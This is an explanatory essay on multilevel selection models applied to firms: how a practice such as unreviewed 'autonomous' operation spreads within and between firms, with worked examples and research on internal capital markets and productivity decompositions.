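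The outcome in the second and third rows can depend on F because b − h·F equals (1 − F)·b + F·(b − h). This is a weighted average of the advantage inside firms, b, and the advantage between them, b − h, with F as the weight on the second. With b = 0.3 and h = 0.5, autonomy declines when F is above 0.6. With b = −0.1 and h = −0.4, it declines when F is below 0.25.

### Firms that are uniform inside

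F rises as each firm settles on one way of working, provided different firms settle on different ones. In the table, b stays at 0.3 and h at 0.5, and only the distribution of the practice between two equal firms changes.

| Autonomous shares | F | Within firms | Between firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | +0.075 | 0 | +0.075 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.36 | +0.048 | −0.018 | +0.030 |
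| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.81 | +0.014 | −0.041 | −0.026 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.050 | −0.050 |

Half of the industry is autonomous in every row, and neither a unit's advantage nor the cost to its firm changes between rows. In general, 1 − F is the size-weighted average of A·(1 − A) across firms, divided by Z·(1 − Z) for the industry. If A is 0 or 1 in every firm, the numerator is zero and F is 1, so only selection between firms remains.

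Something similar happens when animals with similar traits group together. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* explains that this makes each group more uniform, which leaves less room for selection within groups and more for selection between them. Firms can become uniform by other means, such as a company-wide rule on AI. But if all firms adopt and follow the same rule, there is no variation at either level, so F is undefined rather than 1.

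Selection within firms alone would not keep the reviewing firms in the last row as they are. In the example with shares of 0.2 and 0.8, the autonomous shares inside the two firms rise to 0.25 and 0.86 after a year. If b stays positive and nothing else changes, the autonomous share keeps rising in any firm that has some autonomous units. In a firm with none, this process begins once a unit converts.

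Uniform firms also cause a statistical problem, which Shelton and Michod encountered in models of volvocine algae colonies. When every cell in a colony has the same trait, a cell's trait equals its colony's average, so the coefficients of contextual analysis are undefined. Similarly, in an industry with only fully autonomous and fully reviewed firms, a regression could recover b − h, which is −0.2 here, but not b or h separately. Nobody could tell from the data whether an autonomous unit would win resources in a mixed firm.

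Shelton and Michod instead use what they call counterfactual fitness, which is how well a cell from a colony would do if it lived alone. The equivalent for a firm is how fast a unit would grow as an independent company. A spin-off might give some idea of this, but many units depend on their firm's customers, computer systems and credit, so their growth on their own could be a poor guide to their contribution inside the firm.

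### Fixed budgets

Suppose every firm's total budget for the year is set in advance and grows at the same rate, whatever its units do. A unit can then gain only what other units in its firm lose. Biologists call the equivalent case soft selection, which can occur when each group has resources for only a fixed number of offspring, however fit its members are.

In the model, this is the case where h equals b. The growth factor becomes 1 + b·(a − A), which averages 1 in every firm. With b = 0.3, autonomous units have growth factors of 1.24 in the firm at 20% and 1.06 in the firm at 80%. They do worse in the second firm because more of their competitors for the same money are also autonomous. The results of the two methods for this case and the earlier ones are as follows.

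| Case | Nested: within | Nested: between | Contextual: unit's practice | Contextual: firm's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on the firm (h = 0) | +0.048 | +0.027 | +0.075 | 0 |
| Fixed budgets (h = 0.3) | +0.048 | 0 | +0.075 | −0.027 |
| Larger cost (h = 0.5) | +0.048 | −0.018 | +0.075 | −0.045 |

With fixed budgets, the nested equation gives no selection between firms, which seems right because no firm outgrew another. Contextual analysis still gives a negative effect of the firm, though both methods give the same total of +0.048. The condition b > h·F becomes b > b·F, which holds for any positive b unless F is 1. Autonomy therefore spreads wherever firms are mixed, and unhappy customers cannot slow it through selection between firms while budgets stay fixed.

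Okasha works through a similar case with fifty organisms, some large and some small, in five groups of ten. Every group leaves twenty offspring, but large organisms take more of their group's resources, so the small ones fall from 50% of the population to 29%. In the nested equation, the whole change of −0.21 comes from selection within groups. Contextual analysis splits it into −0.35 for the organisms' own size and +0.14 for the composition of their group, because an organism of either size does better in a group with more small ones.

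Okasha admits that selection between groups seems strange when all groups do equally well, but still prefers contextual analysis because a unit's own trait and its group's average are correlated, and correlated influences are normally separated by controlling for one while estimating the other. Another of Okasha's papers from the same year, *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance* (2004), compares the nested equation with two alternatives and finds none of the three wholly satisfactory. The nested equation can indicate group selection when only individuals' own traits matter, and the other two can indicate it when groups don't differ in success.

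For firms, the better description depends on the question. The zero in the nested equation correctly reflects that the market moved no resources from one firm to another. The contextual coefficient is also correct, and shows that an autonomous unit would grow faster if it moved from the firm at 80% to the firm at 20%. Calling this effect "selection between firms" would be misleading, because the unit's gain would come entirely from its new colleagues.

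### Selection of units in firms and selection of whole firms

Okasha defends contextual analysis partly by separating two meanings of "group selection", which biologists often call multilevel selection 1 and 2 (MLS1 and MLS2). In MLS1, a group's success is the average or total number of offspring its members contribute to the next generation. Groups are surroundings in which organisms do well or badly, and the aim is to explain which kinds of organism become common. In MLS2, a group's success is the number of new groups it produces, and the aim is to explain which kinds of group become common. Okasha argues that only MLS2 clearly requires groups to differ in success.

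Suppose a retailer with twenty warehouses splits into two companies with ten each. The number of firms has risen by one, but no warehouse has grown or changed its practice. In a study of which kinds of firm become common, the split would count as reproduction. In the model above, the autonomous share would not change, because the model is an MLS1 model and tracks the resources of units. It could not explain, for example, why an industry comes to have many small firms instead of a few large ones.

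Biologists disagree about how fundamental the distinction is. Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, argues that if groups have a maximum size, their members cannot keep multiplying without also producing more groups, so the two measures of success cannot diverge in the long run. But Bourrat makes an exception for groups that can grow indefinitely, which may well apply to firms because they have no fixed maximum size. A practice could come to be used in most of an industry's work because one firm that used it grew enormously, even if most firms never adopted it.

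### What the numbers say about causes

Contextual analysis looks more like a causal account than the nested equation because it includes a control. But Bourrat (2016), in *Generalizing Contextual Analysis*, argues that both methods fail under soft selection. In the nested equation, a between-group term of zero could mean either that nothing happened at the group level or that two effects cancelled out. For example, autonomous units might bring in extra money for their firm while their mistakes cost it the same amount. The growth factors would then be the same as under fixed budgets.

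Bourrat argues against contextual analysis with an example of black, grey and white organisms in groups that all leave the same number of offspring. Two of the groups have the same average colour but different mixtures, and black organisms leave four offspring each in one group and five in the other. A model in which success depends only on an organism's colour and its group's average cannot explain this, since the same causes would have different effects. Bourrat proposes a hierarchical linear model, which adds a factor for each group, such as the resources available to it.

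This objection doesn't affect the simple model above, because if units are equal in size and either autonomous or not, two firms with the same number of units and the same average must have the same mixture. It would matter if units could be partly autonomous. A firm where every warehouse leaves half its orders unchecked has the same average as one where half the warehouses check everything and the rest check nothing, but competition for budgets could work very differently in the two firms. Adding a factor for each firm would also help if one firm had richer customers.

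Thies and Watson trace the disagreement between the methods to different assumptions about causes. Contextual analysis treats b·a as an absolute advantage, which a unit would have in any company, and −h·A as the effect of the firm. The nested equation corresponds to rewriting the same growth factor as

w = 1 + b·(a − A) + (b − h)·A

On the second reading, b is a unit's advantage over other units in the same firm, which lose as a result, and (b − h)·A is the effect of the firm. With b = 0.3 and h = 0.5, the firm-level harm from full autonomy is 0.5 on the first reading and 0.2 on the second. Both readings give the same growth factors, so no amount of data on practices and growth alone could show which is right.

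An intervention could show whether contextual analysis or the nested equation fits better. Thies and Watson suggest keeping female water striders from leaving aggressive patches. If a male's success then no longer depends on how aggressive his patch is, contextual analysis fits. If his success still depends on it, because males compete for the same females, the nested equation fits better.

In an industry, the equivalent might be an insurer that covers all the harm that autonomous operation brings on a firm from outside, such as lost customers. With that cover, the firm at 80% would have a growth factor of 1.24 if autonomous units bring in their own resources, and 1.00 if they only take resources from other units. Thies and Watson warn that such experiments may not be feasible and that a given case may fit neither set of assumptions. Their analysis also assumes that the effects simply add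 up, which they call a gross simplification. In a firm, the harm could stay small until so few reviewers remain that nobody can deal with a serious failure.

More basically, Bourrat doubts that levels of selection can be independent. A firm's growth is made up of its units' growth, so selection on the firm cannot be a separate force acting on something other than the units. In one test, Bourrat changes the trait of one member of a group while keeping its number of offspring the same. Before the change, contextual analysis gives a selection strength of 0.25 at both levels. Afterwards, it gives 0.15 for individuals and 0.85 for groups, even though only one individual's trait changed. The nested equation fails a similar test.

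The result rules out treating the two terms as separate forces. It is weaker evidence against treating b and h as causes, because the test breaks the link between a member's trait and its success. If a unit became autonomous and its growth responded as the model says, b and h would stay the same. Where the table above shows opposite results for units and firms, this means only that autonomous units do better than their neighbours while firms with more autonomous units do worse than other firms.

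Most researchers now avoid claiming that one formula is right in every case. In *Beyond formal equivalence*, Martins and Nomura (2026) reviewed 94 studies of group and multilevel selection. Of the 68 that discussed whether rival approaches were equivalent, 53 took a qualified position, such as that the mathematics matches but the explanations differ, and three rejected equivalence outright. Martins and Nomura conclude that whether a term in a formula has a causal meaning depends on the process that produced the data.

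Okasha and Otsuka make a similar argument about Price's original equation in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, that something else may cause both the trait and the growth. Managers might first allow autonomous operation in the units with the easiest work. Those units would have grown anyway, so b would look too large. Well-run firms might both adopt more autonomy and win more customers, which would hide part of h. Controlling for the difficulty of the work and the quality of management would help, but a researcher would also need to know how each firm sets its budgets. If a unit keeps what it earns, b may be a real gain to the firm, but if head office divides a fixed sum, the same b is money taken from other units.

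## How firms move resources among their own plants, divisions and teams

Whether head office divides a fixed sum depends largely on whether the firm can raise more money from outside. A firm that can borrow cheaply can expand one plant without taking money from the others. Otherwise, the money for one plant has to come from another. Economists call the way a firm divides investment money among its own parts an internal capital market. Mueller (2016), in *Reallocation of Capital and Labor within Firms*, points out that headquarters can take funds from one plant and give them to another, whereas a bank cannot do this with its borrowers.

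### From a difference in practice to a difference in budget

In the earlier example of the retailer with two warehouses, North sends its orders unchecked and South checks them. Unchecked ordering can become more common through budgeting only if the warehouses still differ when the budget round begins and headquarters has a measure that shows the difference. Cost per truckload would show it, but that measure leaves out the empty shelves that bad orders cause and includes any savings from the motorway next to North.

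Next, the retailer has to allocate money and staff according to the measure. Many firms instead allocate them according to last year's budget or which manager argues best. Staff are also harder to move than money, so a shift from South to North may mean layoffs at South and hiring at North. Sometimes the retailer closes South or opens a third warehouse on North's model. Closing South ends its method unless its staff take it elsewhere, but if the retailer sells South to a rival, the method continues under the new owner. Finally, North has to keep its method as it grows. North can grow without spreading its method if its new clerks come from South and keep checking orders as they did there.

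Two numbers describe the middle of this chain. Let d be the number of points by which the practice improves a warehouse's score, and c the extra growth that each point brings. If nothing else that affects the score is related to the practice, selection within the firm is

Cov(w, z) = c·d·Var(z)

Suppose unchecked ordering improves North's score by ten points and each point brings 1% more growth. With two equal warehouses the variance is 0.25, so North's share of the volume rises from 50% to 52.5%. If the motorway adds another ten points, the share rises to 55%, but only half of the gain comes from the practice. If head office favours whichever warehouse is doing worse, c is negative and North loses volume because its costs are lower.

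Most research on internal capital markets is about c. Much less is known about d, because business censuses record a plant's purchases, sales and employment, but seldom how it works.

### A shorter flight to one plant

Giroud and Mueller (2015), in *Capital and Labor Reallocation within Firms*, tested whether firms shift their budgets toward plants whose prospects improve. They studied plants that suddenly became better investments because a new airline route shortened the trip from headquarters. Managers who can visit a plant easily can supervise it more closely and pass on what they know, so money spent there should earn more. In their example, a Boston company owns plants in Memphis, Chicago and New York. Until 1986, the fastest route to Memphis required changing planes in Atlanta, but then Northwest Airlines began to fly direct. Giroud and Mueller examine what happens at the Memphis plant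 and at the Chicago and New York plants, whose travel times from headquarters did not change.

An airline might add a route to Memphis because the local economy is booming, and the boom might attract investment even without the route. Giroud and Mueller therefore compare each plant with others in the same area and year whose headquarters are elsewhere. Their US Census data cover 1977 to 2005 and contain about 291,000 annual plant records. All the plants belong to publicly traded firms with at least 90% of their employees in manufacturing plants.

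A firm counts as financially constrained here if it scores above the median on an index of how hard it is to raise outside money, based on figures such as cash flow and debt. The table shows the estimated changes in employment.

| | Constrained firms | Unconstrained firms |
|---|---|---|
| Plant with the new route | +1.9% | +2.8% |
| Firm's other plants, on average | −0.6% | +0.1% |
| Gap between them | 2.5 points | 2.7 points |
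| Whole firm | 0.0% | +0.9% |

In constrained firms, the plant with the new route gained about five employees, while all the other plants together lost about six. Investment rose by $186,000 at that plant and fell by $179,000 at the others. Unconstrained firms took nothing from their other plants. They seem to have borrowed and drawn on their cash instead, though the evidence for this is statistically weak.

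Giroud and Mueller emphasise the losses at constrained firms because, in theory, headquarters should take from other plants only when money is short. The mix of practices inside a firm depends more on the gap between the favoured plant and the others, which is almost the same in both columns. The favoured plant gains share whether the other plants shrink or stand still. Access to money changes the last row, because an unconstrained firm grows as a whole. The favoured plant's practices can then also gain through selection between firms.

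The average loss at the other plants is small and only marginally significant, partly because headquarters treated them differently. In constrained firms, the less productive half of these plants lost about 1.1% of their employees, while the more productive half lost hardly any. Plants outside the firm's main industries also lost about 1.1%, and those far from headquarters lost 1.2%. Losses did not depend on whether the firm had recently bought the plant or whether the plant was in the same industry as the favoured one.

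Distance and productivity were essentially uncorrelated, so a method common at remote plants could become less common for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Better reporting may reduce this problem. Giroud had earlier found that shortening the flight to a plant affected it about twice as much before 1986 as after 1995, when managers had email and video calls.

The shift began about a year after the new route opened and then faded. Employment at constrained firms' other plants was 1.7% lower after one year, 1.1% lower after two, and 0.3% lower from the fourth year on, which is indistinguishable from zero. The favoured plant's gain also shrank, from 3.1% to 1.3%. These figures compare employment with its level before the route opened, so some of the lost jobs may have come back. Giroud and Mueller found no effect on plant closures.

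The productivity of constrained firms rose by about 0.2%. Giroud and Mueller take this as evidence that the reallocation was worthwhile, and that managers of the favoured plant had not merely found it easier to fly in and lobby. But the gain came entirely from the favoured plant, whose productivity rose by 0.9%. Firms in the sample average eight or nine plants, so a 0.9% rise at one plant would raise the firm's productivity by about 0.1% even if no money had moved. Given the margin of error, closer supervision alone could explain the gain. The study is better evidence that headquarters took money from the other plants without much harming their productivity.

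The amounts were also small. Suppose a firm has nine plants with 300 employees each, and only one plant uses a certain method. If five jobs move to that plant from the others, the share of the firm's employees working with the method rises from 11.1% to 11.3%. If a second plant adopts the method instead, the share rises to 22.2%, the same increase as from sixty such moves. But a shorter flight is a mild shock, and a stronger one might lead firms to move far more.

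### Are the larger plants the better ones?

Mueller notes that the airline study cannot show whether headquarters allocates money better than outside lenders would have. Ševčík (2016), in *Do Multi-plant Firms Reduce Misallocation*, comes closer to answering this question by comparing the plants of multi-plant firms with those of single-plant firms. In Canadian manufacturing from 2000 to 2003, multi-plant firms owned about 15% of the plants but produced about 77% of value added.

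If resources go where they do the most good, the more productive plants should also be the larger ones. Ševčík measures this by the covariance between a plant's productivity and its share of output. The covariance was higher among the plants of multi-plant firms in all 20 industries. This higher covariance and those plants' higher average productivity together accounted for 1% to 15% of an industry's productivity.

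The percentages are hard to interpret because Ševčík calculates them from an average of logarithms, so measuring output in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would change them. The order of importance would stay the same. For manufacturing as a whole, the better match between size and productivity contributed about ten times as much as the higher average.

But headquarters need not be responsible for the match between plant size and productivity. Suppose one firm owns two equally productive plants with 300 employees each, and another owns two equally unproductive plants with 100 each. Across the four plants, the larger ones are more productive, yet neither firm would gain by moving resources between its own two. Ševčík pools plants from different firms, so part of the result could reflect differences between firms. Some firms may also have bought plants that were already large and productive.

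Another of Ševčík's results fits internal reallocation somewhat better. The smallest plants of multi-plant firms were less productive than small independent plants, while their largest plants were more productive than large independent ones. We would see this pattern if headquarters kept weak plants small and let strong ones grow. Returns on labour and capital were also more equal in industries where multi-plant firms produced more of the output.

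### Picking winners and buying peace

In *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, Stein (1997) makes the theoretical case for having headquarters shift funds toward better projects, which he calls "winner-picking". He writes that "headquarters' job is to pick winners and losers in this competition" (quoted in Brusco and Panunzi 2005). Winner-picking can create value even if the firm cannot raise more money, because the same funds earn more. It may work best when headquarters oversees a few projects in related businesses, because headquarters only has to rank them, and a mistake about the whole industry affects its estimates of every project alike.

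Stein's argument does not require selfless executives, because a chief executive who enjoys running a big company should still prefer, at any given size, to run a more valuable one. Scharfstein and Stein, in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, add division managers with their own ambitions to explain why such an executive would overfund the weakest division.

In their model, a manager divides working time between running the division and polishing a résumé, for instance by accepting needless speaking engagements. Time away from work costs less output in an unproductive division, so managers of weak divisions do more polishing. By the next budget round they have better prospects elsewhere. To keep such a manager, the chief executive must satisfy

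cash pay + γθk(I) ≥ g(r)

The right-hand side is what the manager could get from another employer after spending time r on the résumé. On the left, I is new investment in the division and θ is its productivity, so θk(I) is its output. The manager enjoys a small fraction γ of that output as perks and status.

The chief executive can satisfy the condition with more cash or with more investment. Shareholders would prefer cash, because the investment budget could then go wherever it earned most. But the chief executive is also an employee, bears only part of the cost of a bad investment, and would rather keep the cash. The weak division therefore gets too much capital and the strong one too little, a pattern Scharfstein and Stein call "socialism". They expect it to be worst when divisions differ greatly in strength and the chief executive has weak incentives to perform.

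*The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) reaches a similar conclusion from a different conflict. In its model, headquarters may favour a weak division so that it will cooperate with the others. When divisions have similar resources and opportunities, money flows to the better ones, but as they become more unequal, it can flow to the least efficient. In data on diversified US firms from 1979 to 1993, firms whose divisions had more diverse opportunities misallocated more money and traded at a larger discount to comparable single-business firms. The average discount was 9.6%, according to *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

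Mueller's review gives several reasons to doubt such evidence. The comparison assumes that a conglomerate's division has the same prospects as an independent firm in its industry. But Judith Chevalier found the same apparent cross-subsidies between firms that later merged, before they had a common headquarters. Belén Villalonga found that the discount became a premium with better data on each division's industry.

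Studies of sudden shocks avoid some of these problems but have their own. Owen Lamont found that when the oil price halved in 1986, 26 oil companies cut investment even in their non-oil businesses. This shows that divisions draw on shared funds, but not that headquarters favors the divisions with the best prospects. Naveen Khanna and Sheri Tice studied retailers as Wal-Mart entered their markets, and found that diversified firms moved money out of failing discount chains. That is closer to favoring the best prospects, though the sample had only 25 discount divisions.

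The optimists and pessimists disagree less than they seem to. Stein expects headquarters to allocate resources well across a focused set of projects, and Rajan and colleagues expect the same when divisions are alike. Giroud and Mueller studied manufacturers and excluded large conglomerates with operations in other sectors, so their evidence for winner-picking comes from the kind of firm where even the pessimists expect it. In a conglomerate with very unequal divisions, c could be close to zero or negative, and a practice that made a division more productive might not increase its share of the budget.

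Even a headquarters free of politics would consider more than productivity when ranking divisions. Dai, Giroud and colleagues argue in *A Q Theory of Internal Capital Markets* that it should also consider their risk, and that a firm short of cash may choose to spin off a productive division. The division's practices would then leave the firm with it. Brusco and Panunzi argue that winner-picking can also weaken effort, because a manager who expects headquarters to take the division's profits has less reason to earn them. Firms probably differ a good deal in how well they handle these problems. Giroud, Matvos and colleagues (2022) attribute a large part of the efficiency of internal capital and labour markets to the quality of management in *Managing Resource (Mis)allocation*.

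### Two histories: Intel and IBM

Robert Burgelman's *Fading Memories* (1994) describes how Intel left the memory chip business, where it had started and built its name. The company had since developed microprocessors, which competed with memory chips for scarce factory capacity. A standing rule gave capacity to the products with the highest profit margin per wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are made. As Japanese competitors drove down the price of memory, Intel's production planners kept moving capacity to microprocessors. Top managers still thought of Intel as a memory company and gave memory a large part of the research budget until 1985, when they decided to give up the main memory business. By then, only one of Intel's eight chip factories was still making memories.

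The rule worked because margin per wafer was a fairly good guide to market demand. If planners had allocated capacity by the number of chips sold, or by a division's standing in the company, the factories would probably have kept making memory chips for longer. However, margin per wafer left out the benefit Intel had gained from using memory chips to develop new manufacturing techniques.

This was selection within the firm if the units are product groups, because one group gained capacity that another lost. But a factory that switched from memories to microprocessors need not have grown or shrunk, so in data on factories alone the same change would look like conversion. The case is also more about products than working practices, although each product brought its own skills and routines.

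IBM's normal budget process cut off new businesses too early. In 1999 its chief executive, Louis Gerstner, read in a monthly report that a division had stopped funding a promising project to meet its targets for the quarter. IBM then set up what it called "emerging business opportunities" in fields such as Linux and computing for the life sciences. Each had protected funding and an experienced leader, and headquarters judged it by milestones instead of quarterly profit. The successful ones later joined the regular divisions.

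Charles O'Reilly, Bruce Harreld and Michael Tushman see this as a deliberate and repeatable form of multilevel selection. They credit it with more than $15 billion of growth between 2000 and 2005. That figure is hard to judge, because nobody knows how much of the growth the regular divisions would have produced anyway, and because Harreld was IBM's head of strategy at the time. Their account of the mechanism is more convincing. A new unit loses to an established one on quarterly profit almost by definition, so IBM judged new units by a different measure until they were large enough to compete.

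### Copying a practice instead of moving resources

Intel had to choose between its products because a wafer used for memory cannot also be used for microprocessors. Methods are not scarce in this way, since South can copy North's way of ordering without North losing it.

Giroud, Lenzu and colleagues (2024), in *Propagation and Amplification of Local Productivity Spillovers*, found signs of such copying over long distances. They compared US counties that won one of 47 very large factories opened between 1982 and 1993 with counties that narrowly lost the competition for them. Productivity at existing plants in the winning counties rose by about 4% relative to plants in the losing ones, and the effect was not significant beyond 100 miles.

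Some plants near a new factory belonged to firms that also had plants far away. Productivity rose at those distant plants too, by 1.8% to 2%. The strictest comparison was with plants in the same distant county and industry whose owners had a plant in a county that had competed for the factory and lost. Leaving out every plant within 500 miles of the new factory did not change the result.

Trade with the new factory does not seem to explain the gain, which was no larger in industries that buy from it or sell to it. Firms with plants near a new factory also did not increase their research spending. The gain was larger in industries that draw on the same research or cite each other's patents. The most likely explanation is that the nearby plant learned something from its new neighbour and the firm's other plants then learned it too. But Giroud and colleagues infer this from productivity figures,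 and did not observe which methods spread or whether they spread through visiting staff, manuals or orders from headquarters.

Employment at the distant plants rose by 1.6%, whereas in the airline study a new flight to one plant reduced employment at the other plants of constrained firms. The productivity gains also lasted through the five years after an opening, while the budget shifts in the airline study faded within about three.

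The two cases probably involved different kinds of improvement. A direct flight to Memphis does nothing for supervision in Chicago, so the firm can benefit only by doing more of its work in Memphis. But it can copy a better way of scheduling machines to Chicago. Similarly, if unchecked ordering works at North because of good software and training, the retailer can introduce it at South. If it works because North's customers are unusually predictable, copying it may fail, and moving volume to North makes more sense.

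Copying a practice, when it succeeds, spreads it faster than shifting budgets does. In the earlier example, one budget round raised North's share of the volume from 50% to 52.5%, whereas if South successfully copied North, all of the retailer's volume would come under unchecked ordering at once. North and South would then order the same way, so later budget rounds could no longer shift volume from one practice to the other.

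Copying is harder for headquarters, though, because managers have to work out which of the many things North does differently is responsible for its results. They can move volume there knowing only the results, just as Intel's planners needed only the margin on each wafer.

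## How much change comes from within firms and how much from competition between them

Most of the evidence on the strength of these routes is about productivity, not any particular practice. Economists split an industry's productivity growth into parts that resemble the terms of the Price equation. Some growth comes from existing plants or firms becoming more productive, and some from resources moving to those that were already productive. The rest comes from new producers opening and old ones closing.

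Many of these studies use the method of Foster and colleagues. Holm shows that this method differs from the version of the Price equation that includes entry and exit only in having a separate "cross" term. The meaning of each part depends on whether the members are firms or plants.

| Source of growth | In a study of firms | In a study of plants |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing members become more productive | Conversion and selection within firms | Conversion |
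| Resources move among continuing members | Selection between firms | Selection within firms and between them |
| Members open and close | Selection between firms | Selection within firms and between them |

Neither kind of study separates all three routes. If a retailer moves work from South to North, a study of plants counts this as reallocation, just as it would if South had lost customers to a rival.

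Productivity also depends on much besides practices. If South saves money by dropping its checks, the saving counts as change inside South, but so would the saving from a new conveyor belt. "Conversion" in the table therefore includes every improvement at a plant, whether or not anyone there works differently.

### Danish firms and their industries

Holm applied the nested form to Danish firms grouped into about 300 industries in the 1990s and 361 in the 2000s. These firms employed more than 90% of private-sector workers in the first period and about 80% in the second. The trait is value added per full-time worker, and firm size is the number of full-time workers. The figures below are percentage points of growth, with shares of the total in brackets.

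| Source of growth | 1992–1999 | 2000–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers move between industries | −0.76 (−22%) | +3.34 (15%) |
| Workers move between continuing firms in an industry | +2.19 (64%) | +4.86 (22%) |
| Firms enter | +1.18 (34%) | +6.28 (28%) |
| Firms exit | +1.03 (30%) | +1.23 (5%) |
| Continuing firms change inside | −0.22 (−6%) | +6.89 (30%) |
| Total growth | 3.42 | 22.61 |

In the 1990s, selection among continuing firms and the exit of weak ones together accounted for 94% of productivity growth. But productivity grew by only 3.42% in seven years, so together they added about three percentage points. Selection among continuing firms added more than twice as many percentage points in the 2000s, though its share of growth fell to 22% because the other contributions grew too. These shares can become almost meaningless when growth is low. From 1993 to 1997, productivity grew by 0.81%,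 and selection among firms came to 231% of that.

The study's two levels are industries and firms, so it does not estimate selection among units within a firm. It does show how much omitting a level can distort the results. In the 1990s, Danish jobs were moving into services such as retailing, where output per worker is low. Without the industry level, the growth of an efficient shop would count as lowering productivity, because shops generally produce less per worker than factories.

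Leaving industries out of the analysis lowers the estimate of selection among firms in the 1990s from 2.19 points to 1.81. For the 2000s, it raises the estimate from 4.86 points to 8.11, because workers were moving toward more productive industries, including pharmaceuticals. A study of plants that ignores which firms own them can likewise underestimate or overestimate selection among plants.

The selection term can also be large when a firm's productivity barely predicts its growth. Across the Danish economy, the correlation between a firm's productivity in 2007 and its growth over the next three years was only 0.03. Yet when Holm ignored industries, selection among firms accounted for 83% of productivity growth in those years. When firms differ enormously in productivity, even a weak tendency for the more productive ones to grow can raise the average a lot.

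### One long period or several short ones

Estimates of selection depend heavily on how often researchers measure change. Holm calculated the same growth twice, once from the first and last years alone and once by adding up the results for each year.

| Percentage points of growth | 1992–1998, one step | 1992–1998, yearly | 2000–2008, one step | 2000–2008, yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among firms | 3.59 | 7.15 | 4.76 | 17.19 |
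| Change inside firms | −1.71 | −3.29 | 4.88 | −3.67 |
| Entry | −0.07 | −1.81 | 4.92 | −1.07 |
| Exit | 1.24 | 2.48 | 1.17 | 4.18 |

For 2000 to 2008, using yearly figures more than triples the measured selection among firms and turns the change within firms from a gain into a loss. The total, including selection among industries, is 16.80 points either way. The pattern is not perfectly regular, since two-year steps gave 9.80 points of selection in the 1990s, more than yearly steps did.

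Longer intervals weaken measured selection because a firm's initial productivity predicts its growth poorly over a long period. They also make entrants look more productive, because new Danish firms tended to start below their industry's average but many of the weak ones closed before the interval ended.

Some of the extra selection in the yearly figures may also come from errors in the data. Suppose a firm has 100 workers every year but reports only 80 one year. Its output per worker then looks 25% too high. When it reports the correct number the next year, it seems to have been very productive, grown by a quarter and become less productive. That adds to selection and subtracts from change inside firms, although the firm hasn't changed. Every such error affects the yearly comparisons, but only errors in the first and last years affect a single comparison over the whole period.

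The contribution of selection among Danish firms also varied over the business cycle. In yearly figures, it added 11.56 points during the slack years from 2000 to 2003, 4.52 during the expansion that followed, and 3.20 in the downturn of 2007 to 2010. The low figure for the downturn leaves only weak evidence for Holm's expectation that selection is generally stronger when firms cannot use all their capacity.

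### When the plants have the same owner

The results of plant studies vary even more. According to Holm's review, Foster and colleagues attributed 85% of the growth in US manufacturing labour productivity from 1977 to 1982 to selection when they measured a plant's size by hours worked. They found little selection in most of their other calculations. John Baldwin and Wulong Gu found that selection dominated in Canadian manufacturing from 1973 to 1979 and was negligible in the next two periods. Because these studies compare plants, even the 85% figure does not measure competition between companies.

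*Restructuring and Productivity Growth in UK Manufacturing* (Disney, Haskel and Heden, 2000) comes closest to separating change within firms from change due to competition between them. It uses census data on about 140,000 British manufacturing plants a year from 1980 to 1992, and divides each part of productivity growth according to whether the plant's owner had one plant or several. Firms with several plants employed about 77% of the workers.

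The table covers labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, and total factor productivity (TFP), which also takes account of capital and materials. All figures are percentages of total growth.

| Source of growth | Labour productivity: single-plant firms | Labour productivity: multi-plant firms | TFP: single-plant firms | TFP: multi-plant firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing plants improve | 0.6 | 44.6 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
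| Jobs move among continuing plants (including the cross term) | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 37.1 |
| Plants open and close | 15.9 | 33.2 | 12.8 | 41.1 |

Plants whose owners changed from one group to the other account for the remaining 4% to 5%.

Among single-plant firms, nearly all the growth came from better firms replacing worse ones, which is selection between firms, and almost none came from surviving firms improving. Multi-plant firms contributed much more, and a third of all growth in labour productivity came from the plants they opened and closed. Disney and colleagues had called openings, closures and shifts in market share "external" restructuring, but they conclude that about half of it might be regarded as internal because it happened inside multi-plant firms.

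That conclusion goes a little too far, because the table groups plants by type of owner and does not track individual owners. Suppose a company with two old plants goes bankrupt and another company opens two modern ones. All four plants belong to multi-plant firms, so the improvement counts toward the 33.2%, even though it comes from selection between firms. If one company closes its old plant and opens a modern one, the improvement also counts toward the 33.2%, but it comes from selection within a firm. The study does not show how common each case was.

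In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan attribute virtually all the growth in US retail labour productivity in the 1990s to new shops displacing much less productive ones. A new shop may belong to a new company or an existing chain. If a chain opens a shop that works like all its others, its mix of practices stays the same, and the effect on the industry comes from the chain's growth. If the new shop works differently from the others, selection within the firm has also taken place.

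The British results also depend on the choice of productivity measure. Improvement at continuing plants accounts for 48% of the growth in labour productivity but only 5% of the growth in TFP. Disney and colleagues think surviving plants raised their output per hour largely by cutting jobs and using more capital per remaining worker. In the published version, Disney, Haskel and Heden (2003) attribute 50% of labour productivity growth and 80–90% of TFP growth to external restructuring.

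The contribution of openings and closures to labour productivity also depends on the formula. It falls from 49% to 14% under an older formula that does not compare new and closing plants with the average. Plants that closed had employed half the workforce in 1980, while new plants employed 42% of it in 1992. This smaller share lowers the contribution under the older formula, even though the new plants were more productive than those that closed.

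*A tale of two cycles*, which uses the same census database, finds instead that from 1979 to 1989 most growth came from surviving plants, and that both new plants and those that closed were less productive than the survivors. Disney and colleagues point out that earlier work on those years used only the plants that received the full census form, which makes entry and exit hard to identify. That may explain part of the disagreement.

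### Moving one worker

Nishida, Petrin and Polanec (2013), in *Exploring Reallocation's Apparent Weak Contribution to Growth*, argue that the common formulas can misclassify gains from reallocation as improvements inside plants. The formulas measure the effect of a worker's move using the average output per worker at each plant, but the actual effect depends on how much output that worker adds at each.

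Suppose two plants have ten workers each. The first has expensive machines and produces $200,000 per worker, while the second produces $80,000. But the first plant is overstaffed, so losing a worker would reduce its output by only $40,000, while an extra worker at the second would add $60,000. If one worker moves from the first plant to the second, total output rises by $20,000 and average output per worker rises from $140,000 to $141,000.

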